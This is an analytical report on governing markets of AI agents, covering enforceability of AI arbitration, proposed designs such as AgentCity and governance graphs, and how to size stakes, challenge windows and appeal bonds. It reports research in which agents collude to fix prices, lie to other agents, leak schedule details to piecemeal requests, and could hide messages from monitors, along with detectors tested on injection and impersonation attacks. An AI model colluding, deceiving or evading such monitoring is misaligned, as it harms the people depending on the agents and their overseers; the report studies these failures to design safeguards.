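Oxford Law Blogs argues that crowdsourced decisions on a blockchain are not arbitral decisions. Kleros's pay structure gives this view some support, because jurors earn money by matching other jurors, while an arbitrator has to decide the case on its merits. The Mexican court did not have to settle the question, because it had a human arbitrator's award.

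The 1958 Convention does not expressly require arbitrators to be human, but the laws of France, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates do. If the two firms chose Paris as the legal home of their arbitration and five language models issued the award, a French court could set it aside. Courts in other countries could then refuse to enforce it. If the clause named Internet Court but no legal home, the firms would also argue over which country's law applies.

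Even where the law permits an AI arbitrator, a court can refuse under the Convention to enforce its decision if the loser had no proper notice of the proceedings. Suppose the seller's agent receives a complaint at 3 a.m., files whatever evidence it has, and loses eight minutes later, before the seller's manager knows about the case. The seller could argue that notice to its agent was not notice to the company, or that eight minutes gave it no real chance to respond. The speed that makes AI arbitration attractive for small claims could therefore make its decisions harder to enforce. A simple precaution is to notify a named person at each firm and let either of them pause the case.

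Parties also normally have a right to object to a biased arbitrator. They can't do this effectively if the jurors are anonymous, because they can't tell whether a juror owns the seller's company or competes with it. An AI panel would need to disclose the equivalent information, which is what models the validators run, who operates them and whether either party has a business relationship with the providers. Disclosure would help the loser check for bias, but it would also help a dishonest seller practise on the same models.

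Many arbitration laws require a decision to include reasons unless the parties agree otherwise, and a vote count contains none. Jurors can explain their votes separately, but three jurors may reach the same result for three different reasons. A language model can easily write out reasons, though they may not describe what actually led to its verdict. They would still give the loser something specific to challenge, such as a clause that the model misread.

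If a court decides that a verdict isn't an arbitral award, the verdict may still bind the parties as a term of their contract, much as an expert's valuation can. The winner would then have to sue for breach of contract, without the easier enforcement that the Convention provides. This matters little if the escrow has already paid the full claim, but a lot for the other $39,000 or so.

Individuals in the EU may also be protected by Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If the seller were one person working from home, a fully automated decision that lost them $1,000 might qualify. Companies can rely on an exception for contracts or explicit consent, but the person can then contest the decision and ask for human intervention, which an appeal to twice as many language models would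 not provide.

The simplest solution is to have a human arbitrator make the binding decision. The rules of DecisionLayer, an AI dispute service, provide for one, and so does the AI arbitrator that the American Arbitration Association introduced in November 2025 for construction disputes argued only on paper. The AI drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and can change before issuing. Tomašev and colleagues would let a contract act directly on the AI's pass-or-fail decision, which is faster but leaves the winner with much less to show a foreign court.

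A human signature helps only if the person really decides the case. An arbitrator who spent three minutes on each AI draft could sign 150 awards in seven and a half hours, and the loser could reasonably say the AI had made the decision. The claimant in *LaPaglia v. Valve* raised this kind of challenge in 2025, asking a federal court in California to set aside an award that the arbitrator had allegedly used AI to write. For a $1,000 job, the two firms could let the AI verdict control the escrow and pay an arbitrator for a full review only if one of them objected. The buyer's $40,000 claim would justify a full review from the start.

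## Which complete designs exist for agent societies, and have they been tested?

Several groups have combined registries, escrows, verification and judges into complete designs for governing an agent society. None of them has published a test in which a real agent breaks a rule, people judge the case and a real owner pays a penalty. The tests so far cover parts of the process, such as how fast a blockchain can store a batch of records or whether penalties discourage simulated companies from colluding.

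Many of the proposals also come from one organisation. Anbang Ruan of the NetX Foundation wrote or co-wrote four of the papers in this section, including AgentCity. *III. The Big Idea*, part of NetX's white paper, promotes the same division of powers. NetX stands to gain if people accept the papers' diagnosis, though that doesn't make the papers wrong.

### How AgentCity makes its rules

In AgentCity, agents write the rules for their tasks, software carries them out, and humans judge breaches. Ruan and Zhang want to prevent what they call a "logic monopoly", in which the same group of agents plans, does and evaluates the work, and no human can follow the whole process.

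The agents' power to legislate is narrow. Humans write the contracts that define who may take part and what the economy is for, and those that set the procedures for voting, working and judging. Agents cannot change either kind and control only the contracts for particular tasks, each with a budget, a deadline and a quality threshold.

A proposal for such a contract needs five sponsors. The agents see performance data, take a straw poll, debate for up to three rounds and then rank all the proposals. At least 60% of the agents must vote, and the winner is the proposal that beats the most others in head-to-head comparisons. A program then checks the winner against the constitution, and a clerk agent fills in a contract template with the winning proposal's terms.

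AgentCity gives every agent one vote, whatever its stake or reputation, which favours owners with many agents. The average owner on Moltbook had about 88 agents. A registration stake makes extra agents expensive, but a rich owner could still buy a majority. AgentCity also looks for agents that rank proposals in suspiciously similar ways. Ruan and Zhang calculate that this check would almost certainly detect five agents with identical rankings, even with only five proposals on the ballot.

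However, it would also flag innocent agents. Five proposals can be ranked in 120 ways, so if 200 agents ranked them at random, about three rankings would each be shared by five or more agents. Honest agents would match even more often, because some proposals really are better and many agents run on the same model. Longer ballots would reduce chance matches but not honest agreement.

Once a contract exists, agents bid for the work. With the default weights, each bid gets this score:

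0.6 × reputation × skill match + 0.4 × (1 − price ÷ budget)

Suppose the dataset job has a budget of $1,000, and an ideally skilled agent with a reputation of 0.9 bids $900 and scores 0.58. A newcomer with the same skills starts with a reputation of 0.5 and has to bid less than $300 to win. This rewards a good record, but an agent whose reputation has dropped below 0.5 would do better to register again as a newcomer. Catching owners who try this depends on the ownership chain.

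### One violation in AgentCity

Suppose the seller's agent wins the job and deletes the records of several thousand genuine customers, as before. The Registrar has already confirmed the agent's owner, and the agent commits to its activity log when it finishes. A module called the Guardian then compares the agent's behaviour with the agent's usual pattern and freezes the task if two separate scoring models both rate the behaviour as abnormal. If the agent has always been careless with similar names, its behaviour would probably look normal.

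The file then goes through one of AgentCity's three types of verification. If a human reviewer notices the missing customers, the task fails and the case can go to the Override Panel, a group of human adjudicators. At least five must take part, and Ruan and Zhang recommend seven. Nobody connected to a participating agent may judge the case, and a two-thirds majority can slash the stake of an adjudicator who misbehaves.

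The panel can freeze operations, order sanctions and amend the constitution. The power to amend fits badly with a design based on the separation of powers, because the people who decide whether an agent broke the rules can also change the most important ones.

If the panel finds against the seller, the agent's owner can lose the stake, and the panel can freeze all of that owner's agents. The agent's reputation also falls, but perhaps not by much, so most of the deterrence has to come from the stake. Each new reputation is a weighted average of the old one and the latest score. If the old reputation counts for 90%, an agent at 0.8 drops to 0.72 after a job that scores zero. Reputation adjusts pay by up to 25% in either direction, so this owner would earn about $40 less on the next $1,000 job.

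The agents can then rewrite the failed task and try again, up to three times. The slashed stake goes to a common treasury, which pays for insurance, governance rewards and transaction fees, so the buyer doesn't automatically receive it. The treasury may not be a reliable source of compensation, because Ruan and Zhang estimate that with the default settings it would take in $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700. They expect the human principals to adjust the settings until the treasury balances.

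Under AgentCity, the buyer can sue a named owner for the $40,000 that the buyer owes its clients. The panel's finding might be useful evidence, but an ordinary court would still have to decide the claim and collect the money.

### The AgentCity experiment has no results yet

Ruan and Zhang plan to use 50 to 1,000 agents in the unfinished experiments. In the five-agent pilots, the simulated economy created a conflict between private gain and shared resources, agents with different assigned personalities behaved differently, and the rules made a measurable difference. The pilots did not test governance on a real blockchain.

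In the main experiment, 200 agents will share a limited pool of resources and try to complete ten projects over 200 rounds. About 60% will be cooperative, 25% self-interested and 15% adversarial. Halfway through, the researchers will add 15 hostile agents, remove 20 of the most reputable ones and declare a finished project a failure. A second experiment will vary the number of agents. In its smallest version, hostile agents will make up 23 of the 65 agents after the halfway disruption, slightly more than the one-third the design is supposed to tolerate.

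The main experiment compares four versions of the economy, with ten runs each. The first has no rules, the second puts the rules in the agents' prompts, the third enforces them with smart contracts, and the full version adds economic incentives and judging. Ruan and Zhang predict that the full version will complete more than 80% of its projects and the version without rules less than 40%. They also say in advance which results would count against them.

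Even good results would be weak evidence for the hybrid design. The full version adds incentives and judging together, so if it does better, nobody will know which of them helped. The judge is also a program that follows fixed rules, and Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that it will be more consistent than people. Most importantly, no version enforces the same rules with an ordinary database, so the experiment could show that agents obey enforced rules better than written requests, but not that the enforcement needs a blockchain.

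### A blockchain for agents

*AGNT2* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes a blockchain for an economy of AI agents, with basic operations for requesting a service, answering the request and paying for it. Ruan and Zhang aim for 300,000 to 500,000 transactions per second but say that current methods of publishing the data would probably limit the system to between 10,000 and 100,000. Nobody has deployed it, and only selected components have been measured in prototypes. The other evidence comes from simulations and calculations.

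They make a more careful case for using a blockchain than most of the other proposals do. They accept that firms with an existing relationship can do much of this off-chain. Among strangers, though, a newcomer would have to decide which private record-keeper to trust, whereas anyone can check a reputation on a single public ledger. A blockchain can also link payments to five agents so that either all go through or none does. This protects the buyer, but if the fifth agent fails, the other four may have worked for nothing.

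The system would settle disputes over whether a computation ran correctly. But Ruan and Zhang list poor service, or "garbage output", as the typical dispute between agents, and they leave such disputes to future work. The dataset case is a dispute of this kind.

### The Judicial DAO

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, applies the separation of powers to a whole economy of "agent enterprises", AI agents that operate as legally identifiable businesses. Agents would work inside trusted execution environments, and a separate branch would check each output before anyone released it or took an irreversible step. That branch could escalate cases to the Judicial DAO, a court run as a decentralized autonomous organization.

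The system would respond to a violation in four steps. First, it would check the act against a charter that defines misconduct. Second, enforcement agents would collect hardware-signed records, and another institution would impose sanctions. Third, a political institution would update the rules for the entire economy. Fourth, the system would slash the offender's stake and suspend its small payments, leaving the offender without money to operate.

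Learning from every violation makes mistakes more harmful. If the court wrongly blamed the seller's agent in the dataset job, the mistake could lead to a bad rule for every data cleaner. A new rule should apply only to later conduct, since punishing the seller under a rule written after the job would be unfair.

The financial penalties affect only money and business inside the system. The buyer would again need an ordinary court for the other $40,000, and "legally identifiable" would have to mean that a real legal system recognises the agent's business. Ruan also acknowledges that it is unclear when everyone involved would have reason to accept a DAO's decisions. The paper's case study, on settling payments across borders, illustrates the design but does not test it.

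The stakes in this economy would be in NetX's own token. NetX's white paper claims stronger guarantees than any human institution, with "every violation automatically enforced", but the AgentCity paper, by NetX's researchers, says that it can't guarantee competent judges.

### The audit of OpenClaw

Ruan also audited the OpenClaw ecosystem in *Governance by Design*, using a theory by the American sociologist Talcott Parsons. According to Parsons, every lasting society has to obtain resources, pursue common goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. Ruan divided each function into four, and each of those into four again, which gave 64 yes-or-no questions. He found that OpenClaw covered at most 19% of them, or about 12, based on public documentation. With different assumptions, the figure ranged from 17% to 30%.

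Ruan found mostly technical infrastructure, with almost no active governance and no coordination between the institutions. He saw the same pattern in the wider technology for agents, including x402 and ERC-8004.

One objection is that Ruan devised both the criteria for judging frameworks and the design meant to meet them. The criteria are also very demanding. He concludes that an agent society that followed five major frameworks at once, including the EU AI Act, would still lack a proper institutional architecture. One function missing from all five is "kinship and socialization", which matters in a village but has no obvious equivalent among programs that shop and write code. Ruan gives this gap the same weight as the lack of a way to settle disputes.

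Another weakness Ruan acknowledges is that the theory expects the parts of a society to work together, but hostile agents will treat institutions as obstacles. He therefore uses the theory to specify what an agent society needs, not to predict how agents will behave.

It is plausible, even without the theory, that OpenClaw had few working institutions in March 2026. The 19% figure adds little until independent raters have scored some established organisations on the same questions. If eBay scored only 30%, for example, the scale would be measuring something other than whether strangers can trade safely.

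### Distributed Legal Infrastructure

Chaffer and colleagues, mostly from universities including McGill, Berkeley and L'Aquila, leave more room for existing law. Their proposal has five parts, starting with the permanent agent identities described earlier. The second part would write rules in a form that programs can read, so that a developer could check an agent's plans against them before deployment. The third would settle disputes with Kleros-style juries and further tiers of judges.

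The fourth part relies on markets and public policy, including disclosure, labels, audits, competition law and insurance. In the dataset job, an insurer might cover the buyer's $40,000 and then charge the seller more the next year. But insurers need to know how often agents cause losses and how large those losses are, and nobody has much data on either yet.

Under the fifth part, an agent's identity, mandate, evidence and past rulings would follow it between platforms and countries. This is probably the hardest part to achieve, because a suspension in one marketplace has no effect in another unless that marketplace agrees to enforce it, and marketplaces that compete for agents have a reason to refuse. If all marketplaces agreed, a wrong ruling would also follow the agent everywhere.

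Chaffer and colleagues don't want one authority to replace the others. They note that existing law can hold a principal liable for choosing or supervising an agent negligently, or for the agent's own acts if the principal had enough control over the agent. The buyer could therefore sue the seller's firm for using an agent with a record of careless deletions. The infrastructure would supply evidence of that record, and the court would apply ordinary law. The proposal is a conceptual framework, and the group has not tested it as a whole.

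### The Hyperledger Fabric prototype

*Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, by researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University and Shanghai University, reports on working software. The software uses Hyperledger Fabric, a program for permissioned blockchains, on a network with five computers that put transactions in order. After every 128 agent records, the regulator's server checks the signatures and stores a single hash for the batch on the blockchain.

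The tests measured how well the system detects misbehaviour and how long it takes to store a batch. For detection, *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* used a public set of attacks on groups of cooperating agents, including hidden instructions, impersonation and collusion. All the agents ran on Qwen3-8B, a small language model. The researchers scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Their detector scored on average 15.0% higher than one earlier method and 16.6% higher than another. These are relative gains, so a rise from 0.70 to about 0.81 would count as 15%.

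A detector that scores well on a set of attacks can still raise many false alarms in ordinary use. Suppose one job in a hundred is malicious, and the detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of honest jobs. Out of 1,000 jobs, it would flag nine malicious ones and about 50 honest ones. In the prototype, such a false alarm can restrict an agent's future work.

The system usually stored a batch in less than 174 milliseconds, and in less than 323 milliseconds 99% of the time. It spent most of that time getting the computers to agree and write to the ledger. These times exclude the wait for a batch to fill, which takes more than two minutes if the agents together produce one record per second. The system therefore responds in under a second only when traffic is heavy.

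Neither test examined the quality of the system's rulings. When a dispute arises, a program looks for known violations, such as using a tool without permission or contradicting an earlier message. It then sends the blockchain a code for the violation, a code for the penalty and a proof that the evidence is in the stored records. The seller's agent in the dataset job had permission to delete duplicates and followed its instructions as it understood them, so the program might find no violation. The arbitration is supposed to work without human intervention, so an owner who disagreed with a penalty would probably have to challenge the regulator in court.

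### Penalties for colluding agents

*Institutional AI* (2026) has better evidence that penalties change what agents do. It sets out the rules in a governance graph, a public map of the positions an agent can be in. The graph also lists the evidence that moves an agent between positions, the penalties that follow and the ways to recover good standing. Software looks for signs of collusion, applies the listed penalty and adds an entry to a log that the software cannot rewrite.

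The governance graph was tested in a simulated market where agents, acting as companies, choose how much to produce. If they all produce less, prices rise and customers lose out. With no governance, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs. The governance graph cut this to 5.6%, or five runs out of 90. Adding a written ban on collusion to the agents' prompts made no reliable difference.

The effect was large and held across six combinations of language models. But the same researchers designed both the penalties and the test, and their software was set up in advance to detect the kind of collusion being tested. A real company could also hide its messages or abandon a penalised agent. If agents in a real market fixed prices, competition authorities and courts would still have to deal with the companies behind them.

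The graph doesn't need a public blockchain, since a market operator could keep the log on its own server. The experiment therefore supports the use of sanctions but doesn't show whether a shared ledger would improve them. Chaffer and colleagues include governance graphs in their machine-readable rules, so the result also somewhat supports that part of their proposal.

### The social harness

In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), Chugh, Singh and colleagues at the University of Washington studied what goes wrong when agents with different owners try to work together. A harness is the software around a language model that manages its memory, tools and messages. The group's funders include a university programme with partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

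OpenClaw agents had to arrange meetings between a professor and one or more teaching assistants, with ten runs for each setup. When all the agents ran on GPT-5.4 and kept a separate memory for each conversation, they succeeded in 50% of runs with one assistant and 20% with seven. When the professor's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, every run with three or more assistants failed because that agent couldn't combine what different people had told it. Once each agent had a single memory for all its conversations, the setup with Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in nine of ten runs with seven assistants.

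None of these agents was dishonest, so slashing their stakes wouldn't have helped. Some apparent violations in an agent society will be similar failures, which better software will fix more cheaply than a court.

Dishonest agents caused different problems. One falsely told another agent that its existing appointment had been cancelled. The lie worked in every run when all the agents used GPT-5.4, and in 20 to 30% of runs when one of them used Claude. In another test, several students' agents each asked about one day of the professor's week. In every run, the professor's agent revealed free times and the names of appointments, which an attacker could combine. Each request looked harmless, so the professor's agent had no good reason to complain.

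Chugh and colleagues propose five layers of protection. The lowest gives agents identities that others can verify, and the second delivers messages reliably and in order. The third is a personal firewall that rejects suspicious messages, and the fourth sets shared rules for who may speak and when a decision is final. The top layer consists of institutions that investigate misconduct. Each agent would keep a signed record of its conversations, and an institution could revoke an offender's access. In the dataset job, these records would show whether the buyer's agent had called certain customers duplicates, with no need for a blockchain.

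Chugh and colleagues leave open who would write the rules, what the rules would forbid and what the penalties would be. A court or an AgentCity panel could make these decisions. The experiments show that current agents fail in these ways, but the group has not yet tested whether its harness would prevent these failures.

### The designs compared

| Design | Who makes the rules? | Who verifies? | Who decides disputes? | Who carries out decisions? | Evidence |
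|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCity | Humans write the constitution, and agents write task rules | Smart contracts, duplicate services and human reviewers | A human panel | Smart contracts | Five-agent pilots; main results pending |
| Agent enterprises | A charter and a political institution | A separate branch | A Judicial DAO | Institutions that cut off stakes and payments | A worked example |
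| Distributed Legal Infrastructure | Several public and private authorities | Credential checks, rule checks and auditors | Kleros-style juries and further tiers | Platforms that honour the rulings | A conceptual proposal |
| Hyperledger Fabric prototype | Regulators | The regulators' software | A program that matches evidence to rules | A permissioned blockchain | Tests of detection and speed |
| Governance graph | Whoever publishes the graph | Monitoring software | A program that applies the graph | The market's software | A simulated market |
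| Social harness | Left open | Personal firewalls and signed records | Left open | Firewalls that block offenders | Tests of current agents, without the harness |

Dispute resolution is the part of these designs with the least evidence. AgentCity plans to use a program in place of its human panel during testing, and the Fabric researchers measured how long it took to store records but didn't check whether any ruling was right. Researchers could test a human panel by giving it a set of disputed jobs and having independent experts mark its answers, which would require neither a thousand agents nor a blockchain.

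## How should stakes, waiting periods and appeals be set?

Whichever design a market adopts, someone has to set values such as the size of each agent's stake, how long a buyer has to object and how long a ruling stays open to appeal. These are hard to set because agents act in seconds, while the forums that judge them take anywhere from minutes to more than a year.

AI juries are the fastest. TokenPost reports that GenLayer processes a transaction in about 100 seconds and typically reaches a final ruling in under 30 minutes, though these are probably the company's own figures. Juries of human token holders need days. Aragon Court, an earlier service of this kind, allowed seven days for arguments and two days each for committing votes, revealing them, appealing and confirming the appeal, according to Aragon's *What is the current duration of the different stages of a dispute?* These stages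 take 15 days in total, before a second jury votes.

The median wait for a small claims trial in England and Wales was 36.1 weeks at the end of 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026). The Law Gazette reports that by April to June 2026 the wait was 41 weeks for small claims and 55.9 weeks for larger claims. In the United States, the fastest federal court in 2025 took a median of 16.4 months to complete a civil trial, according to Tata's *2 'Rocket Dockets' And The Rules That Propel Them* (2026).

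Courts rule much faster when asked only to keep things as they are, but a judge who rules within a few days has seen little of the evidence. Legal Newsline's *Study* reports that judges in Harris County, Texas, took an average of 22 days to rule on a temporary restraining order in 2024 but only four in 2025, after the state created new courts.

The table shows how many more jobs an agent could finish before each decision if it completed one an hour.

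| Decision | Time taken | Jobs finished meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| AI jury | Under 30 minutes | 0 |
| Restraining order, Harris County | 4 days | 96 |
| Token-holder jury, first round | 15 days | 360 |
| Small claims trial, England and Wales | 41 weeks | About 6,900 |
| Trial of a larger claim, England and Wales | 55.9 weeks | About 9,400 |

In the same quarter of 2026, 94% of English judgments were default judgments, which a claimant can get without a trial when the defendant fails to respond in time. If the seller in the dataset job ignored the claim, the buyer might have a judgment within weeks, but it would still have to collect the money.

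### How large a stake deters cheating?

Suppose a dishonest seller gains *g* from a bad job and gets caught with probability *p*. If caught, it loses the gain and its stake, *S*. On average, cheating earns:

(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *S*

Cheating stops paying when this is zero or less, so the stake has to be at least:

*S* = *g* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

If the seller gains $1,000 by cheating and has a 20% chance of getting caught, the stake has to be $4,000. Court penalties can replace part of that stake. If a court has a 30% chance of collecting another $10,000 from a caught seller, the average extra penalty is $3,000, and a $1,000 stake is enough.

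This is an illustration with invented numbers. It assumes that owners know *p* and are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average result. The answer is very sensitive to *p*:

| Chance of getting caught | Stake without a court | Stake with a court |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1,000 | None |
| 20% | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| 10% | $9,000 | $6,000 |
| 5% | $19,000 | $16,000 |

Nobody has measured *p*, the chance of catching a bad job, for agents' work. If a market sets the stake at $4,000 but catches only 10% of bad jobs, a cheat makes an average profit of $500 on each bad job. Better checking is therefore often worth more than a larger penalty.

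The 0.3 is also a guess. The Ministry of Justice counted 297,000 judgments and 32,000 warrants in the last quarter of 2025, but its figures don't show how many winners got their money. The chance of collecting from an owner nobody can find is zero. A market could therefore ask for $1,000 from agents with a registered, reachable owner and $4,000 from the rest, which would give honest owners a reason to register even if no law required it.

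The formula also assumes a separate stake for each job. Suppose an agent delivers ten bad files on one $4,000 stake before any forum has ruled, and each file independently has a 20% chance of detection. The agent keeps $8,000 of its gains on average. It has an 89% chance of losing the stake, an average loss of about $3,570, so its average profit is still more than $4,400.

A market can prevent this by requiring a new stake for every open job, but a slow forum makes that very expensive. If a jury takes 15 days and an agent accepts one job an hour, the agent would have 360 jobs open at once and need $1.44 million in stakes. Limiting the number of open jobs is cheaper, but it sacrifices some of the speed that made agents attractive.

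### What honest agents pay

A stake also costs honest sellers money. If the forum wrongly slashes 2% of them, they lose an average of $80 a job at the $4,000 stake and $20 at the $1,000 stake. If each stake is locked for a year and the money could have earned 5% elsewhere, they lose another $200 or $50. On a $1,000 job, these costs total 28% of the price at the higher stake and 7% at the lower one.

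The cost of the lock is easier to reduce. If $4,000 is locked for only a week, the lock costs about $4, and nearly all of the remaining cost comes from wrongful slashing. An honest seller would then gain more if the forum made half as many mistakes than if it finished in an hour.

The saving from the lower stake depends on whether the court examines the case afresh, which lets it reject a mistaken finding. If the court accepts the forum's finding instead, the 2% of honest sellers who lose their stakes also face the average $3,000 court penalty. That adds an average of $60 a job, equal to what the lower stake saved in wrongful slashing.

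Mistakes also weaken deterrence, because an honest seller can lose its stake too. With a 2% error rate, the higher stake has to rise from $4,000 to about $4,440 (the $800 average gain from cheating, divided by 0.18) to have the same effect.

A large company with thousands of agents can treat the 2% as a running cost, but a person working from home with one agent and $4,000 in savings can't. Large stakes may therefore drive out small honest sellers while a well-funded cheat stays in the market.

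### How long should the challenge window be?

Much of the research on challenge windows concerns optimistic rollups, networks that process transactions away from Ethereum and post the results there. Like an answer at UMA, a result stands unless somebody challenges it within the window, which is about a week on the major rollups. A successful challenge reverses the result and typically slashes the stake of whoever posted it (*Unaligned Incentives*, 2025). The three leading rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, held over $30 billion in February 2025.

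Rollups chose a one-week waiting period because an attacker with enough of Ethereum's stake could keep a challenge out of the blocks (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025, *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*). The Ethereum community widely believes that such an attack could last at most seven days before users moved to a new version of the chain without the attacker. The length of the wait has little to do with how long it takes to check a result.

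Berger and colleagues study a cheaper attack, in which the attacker bribes whoever produces each block to leave the challenge out. In their basic model, the attacker can guarantee success only with a budget of at least:

*D* × (*T* − *N* + 1) ÷ *N*

Here *D* is the challenger's budget, *T* is the number of blocks in the window, and *N* is the number of transactions the challenger must get included. The attacker has to keep winning blocks throughout the window, while the challenger needs only a few successes.

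In the dataset job, the buyer needs one transaction to object and might pay up to $10 for it. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so a week has 50,400 blocks, and keeping the objection out at $10 per block would cost the seller $504,000. A 30-minute window has 150 blocks and would cost $1,500, still more than the seller could gain from one job. But if the dispute required ten transactions from the same $10 budget, the buyer would have only $1 for each, and the seller could prevent the buyer from completing them within 30 minutes for $141. A procedure with many steps therefore needs a longer window or a challenger with more money.

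Censorship therefore isn't a good reason to hold a $1,000 escrow for a week. The buyer mostly needs time to find the fault, and it may not notice the missing customers until one of them complains. A few working days would give a person time to check the file, whereas an agent might approve it in seconds using the same mistaken rule as the seller's agent.

A challenge window is also useless if nobody checks. One honest checker is enough to catch a false rollup result, but *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022) points out that it is cheapest to assume somebody else has checked. Challengers also risk their own stake, as at UMA, and receive part of the operator's stake if they are right. A model in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) suggests that these incentives do not produce the behaviour rollups rely on.

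If it costs $5 to check a job and a successful challenge earns $2,000, checking pays only if more than one job in 400 is bad. If the stakes deter nearly all cheating, outsiders will stop checking, and *p* will fall until cheating pays again. The buyer has its own reason to check its file, but perhaps nobody has much reason to check an agent's smaller promises, such as deleting its copy of the data afterwards. Random audits would help, because the market would pay for them even when cheating was rare. But if audits covered only one job in 20 and nobody else checked, the stake would have to be at least $19,000.

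*Why Kailua Unlocks Fast Finality*, by the proof-software maker RISC Zero, argues that proofs could shorten a rollup's window to about an hour. It says that a dishonest majority of Ethereum's validators would defeat any dispute system, even one with a window of several years. Berger and colleagues would presumably answer that a week gives people time to abandon the dishonest majority. Either way, such a proof wouldn't settle the dataset dispute.

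### When a court reverses a final payment

Ethereum makes it very expensive to undo a finalised transaction, which eth2book's *Casper FFG* calls economic finality. To reverse a finalised block, attackers would have to control more than a third of the staked ether, and the network could then slash their stakes. Finality normally takes about 13 minutes. Arbitrum also offers "soft finality", an almost instant confirmation that depends on the honesty and availability of the computer that orders its transactions. An agent that hands over a valuable file after only a soft confirmation takes a small risk.

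A court ruling can stay open to appeal for weeks after it takes effect, and a higher court may overturn it long after that. Suppose the escrow pays the seller on an AI jury's verdict, and a judge rules for the buyer 41 weeks later. The judge can't cancel the old transaction but can order the seller to make a new payment of $1,000. A court can therefore reverse the outcome even though the blockchain transaction is final, but only if whoever must pay can be found and has the money.

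Systems can delay finality for their own appeals. At GenLayer, for example, a slash becomes final only after the window for appeals closes. That window would have closed long before the judge ruled. The designer has four main ways to deal with the gap:

| Method | While the money is in the contract | Once it has left |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed payment | Keeps all of it available for a later ruling | Does nothing |
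| Partial release | Keeps part of it available | Does nothing for the part already paid |
| Insurance fund | Can usually stay out of the case | Pays the buyer, up to the fund's limit |
| Compensation afterwards | Rarely needed | Makes the seller repay, if it can |

Delaying payment is the simplest option. Holding $1,000 for 28 days, the usual time limit for challenging an English arbitral award, costs the seller about $4 in lost interest. Holding it for 41 weeks costs about $39. For a small firm that has to pay its staff, the wait may be a bigger problem than the lost interest.

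*Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) describes how rollup users who can't wait for a window to close can get paid immediately by liquidity providers, who then wait for the withdrawal themselves. A provider can rerun the transactions to confirm that the withdrawal is valid, but someone who bought the seller's claim on the dataset escrow would have to predict a forum's decision. If the seller had a 10% chance of losing, the buyer would want a discount of at least $100.

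Partial release helps the seller's cash flow but weakens deterrence. If the contract pays $700 at once and can't get it back, a seller who is later caught keeps that money. To keep the same deterrence, the stake has to rise by $700, from $4,000 to $4,700. Locking up that extra $700 cancels the cash-flow benefit, so partial release makes sense mainly when courts can recover the money from the seller's other assets.

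An insurance fund can compensate the buyer without first recovering the original payment. If 1% of jobs are reversed and each reversal leaves $1,000 that can't be recovered, the fund needs about $10 per job plus its running costs. The fund also attracts fraud, because one owner can run both the buying and selling agents, stage a dispute and collect the compensation. It therefore has to check who owns the agents. It also needs the right to recover its losses from the seller, because otherwise compensating buyers would make cheating less risky for sellers.

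Compensation afterwards is more reliable if the party who benefits from an early decision puts up security. In a freezing-order case before the DIFC Courts (2026), the claimant applied to pay $5 million into the courts' escrow account to back its promise to compensate the other side for any losses from the freeze that the claimant should have to cover. An escrow could let the seller take its $1,000 before the appeal period ends if a bank guarantees repayment. Without security, the buyer has to trace the money. The DIFC Courts have approved Crystal Intelligence, a blockchain analytics company, to trace digital assets in their cases, but tracing is unlikely to be worth the cost for $1,000.

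A small job could have a short waiting period, with insurance to cover later reversals. The buyer's $40,000 claim would justify the paperwork for a bank guarantee or a court-ordered freeze.

### The price of an appeal

Setting appeal periods involves much guesswork. Kleros sends each dispute through evidence, voting, appeal and execution stages, and its *What happens during a dispute?* says that each court sets its own periods. Kleros advises court designers to allow enough time without unnecessary delay, and to consider whether outsiders will help fund appeals and whether jurors in the higher court have the right skills. The community then votes on the settings.

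The appeal bond is easier to calculate. If one first verdict in ten is wrong and the appeal panel always corrects it, a losing party who knows nothing else about the case has a 10% chance of winning back $1,000. With a bond of $111, its average gain is about zero (0.1 × $1,000 ≈ 0.9 × $111). A seller with good evidence and a 70% chance of winning would still expect to gain about $667, so this bond discourages hopeless appeals without deterring strong ones. A bond of $1,000 would discourage anyone whose chance was below 50%, including many people with a reasonable case.

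These figures apply only if the loser can afford the bond. They also leave out the benefit of delay, which matters when the losing agent can keep taking jobs until the appeal ends. A forum can remove that benefit by restricting the agent during the appeal.

### Warnings, rate limits and suspensions

Taking an agent's whole stake for a first mistake is crude. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes graduated penalties for a shared knowledge base that AI agents write and review. Violations lead first to a warning, then to a rate limit, a suspension and eventually a ban, and coordinated abuse counts more heavily than bad content. The graduated approach draws on Elinor Ostrom's research into how communities manage shared resources.

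In a market like the one for cleaned datasets, slashing the stake could come near the end of this sequence. A mistaken warning does little harm, and a forum can lift a suspension, but refunding a slashed stake requires new money. Serious fraud should still lead straight to suspension, since a warning would only prompt the offender to act faster.

The rate limit is especially useful because it brings the agent's pace closer to the forum's. An agent limited to one job a day can finish 15 jobs during a 15-day jury case instead of 360, and 287 jobs before a small claims trial instead of about 6,900. The agent also needs far fewer stakes. An honest agent loses some business under the limit, so the forum should lift it as soon as it clears the agent.

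Johnson treats broken agents differently from dishonest ones. Random errors suggest a fault, while errors that consistently favour one side suggest manipulation. A broken agent goes into quarantine, where its votes count for less and its work waits in a low-priority queue, but it doesn't move closer to a ban. If nobody repairs it within a set time, the ordinary sanctions apply. A dishonest owner could exploit this by making deliberate errors look random, which is one reason for the time limit.

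The evidence for the sanctions is very thin. Johnson simulated 100 agents for 500 rounds, with 30 runs in each of two scenarios, and no agent broke enough rules within 50 rounds to receive even the lowest sanction. The reputation system may already have taken influence away from the bad agents, or the thresholds may have been too lenient. Yet the results list 3.3% and 6.8% of honest or broken agents as having received serious sanctions. The same percentages appear when the sanctions are switched off, so they can't be real rates of wrongful punishment and can't be used to judge whether 2% is realistic.

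### Does a penalty deter the agent or its owner?

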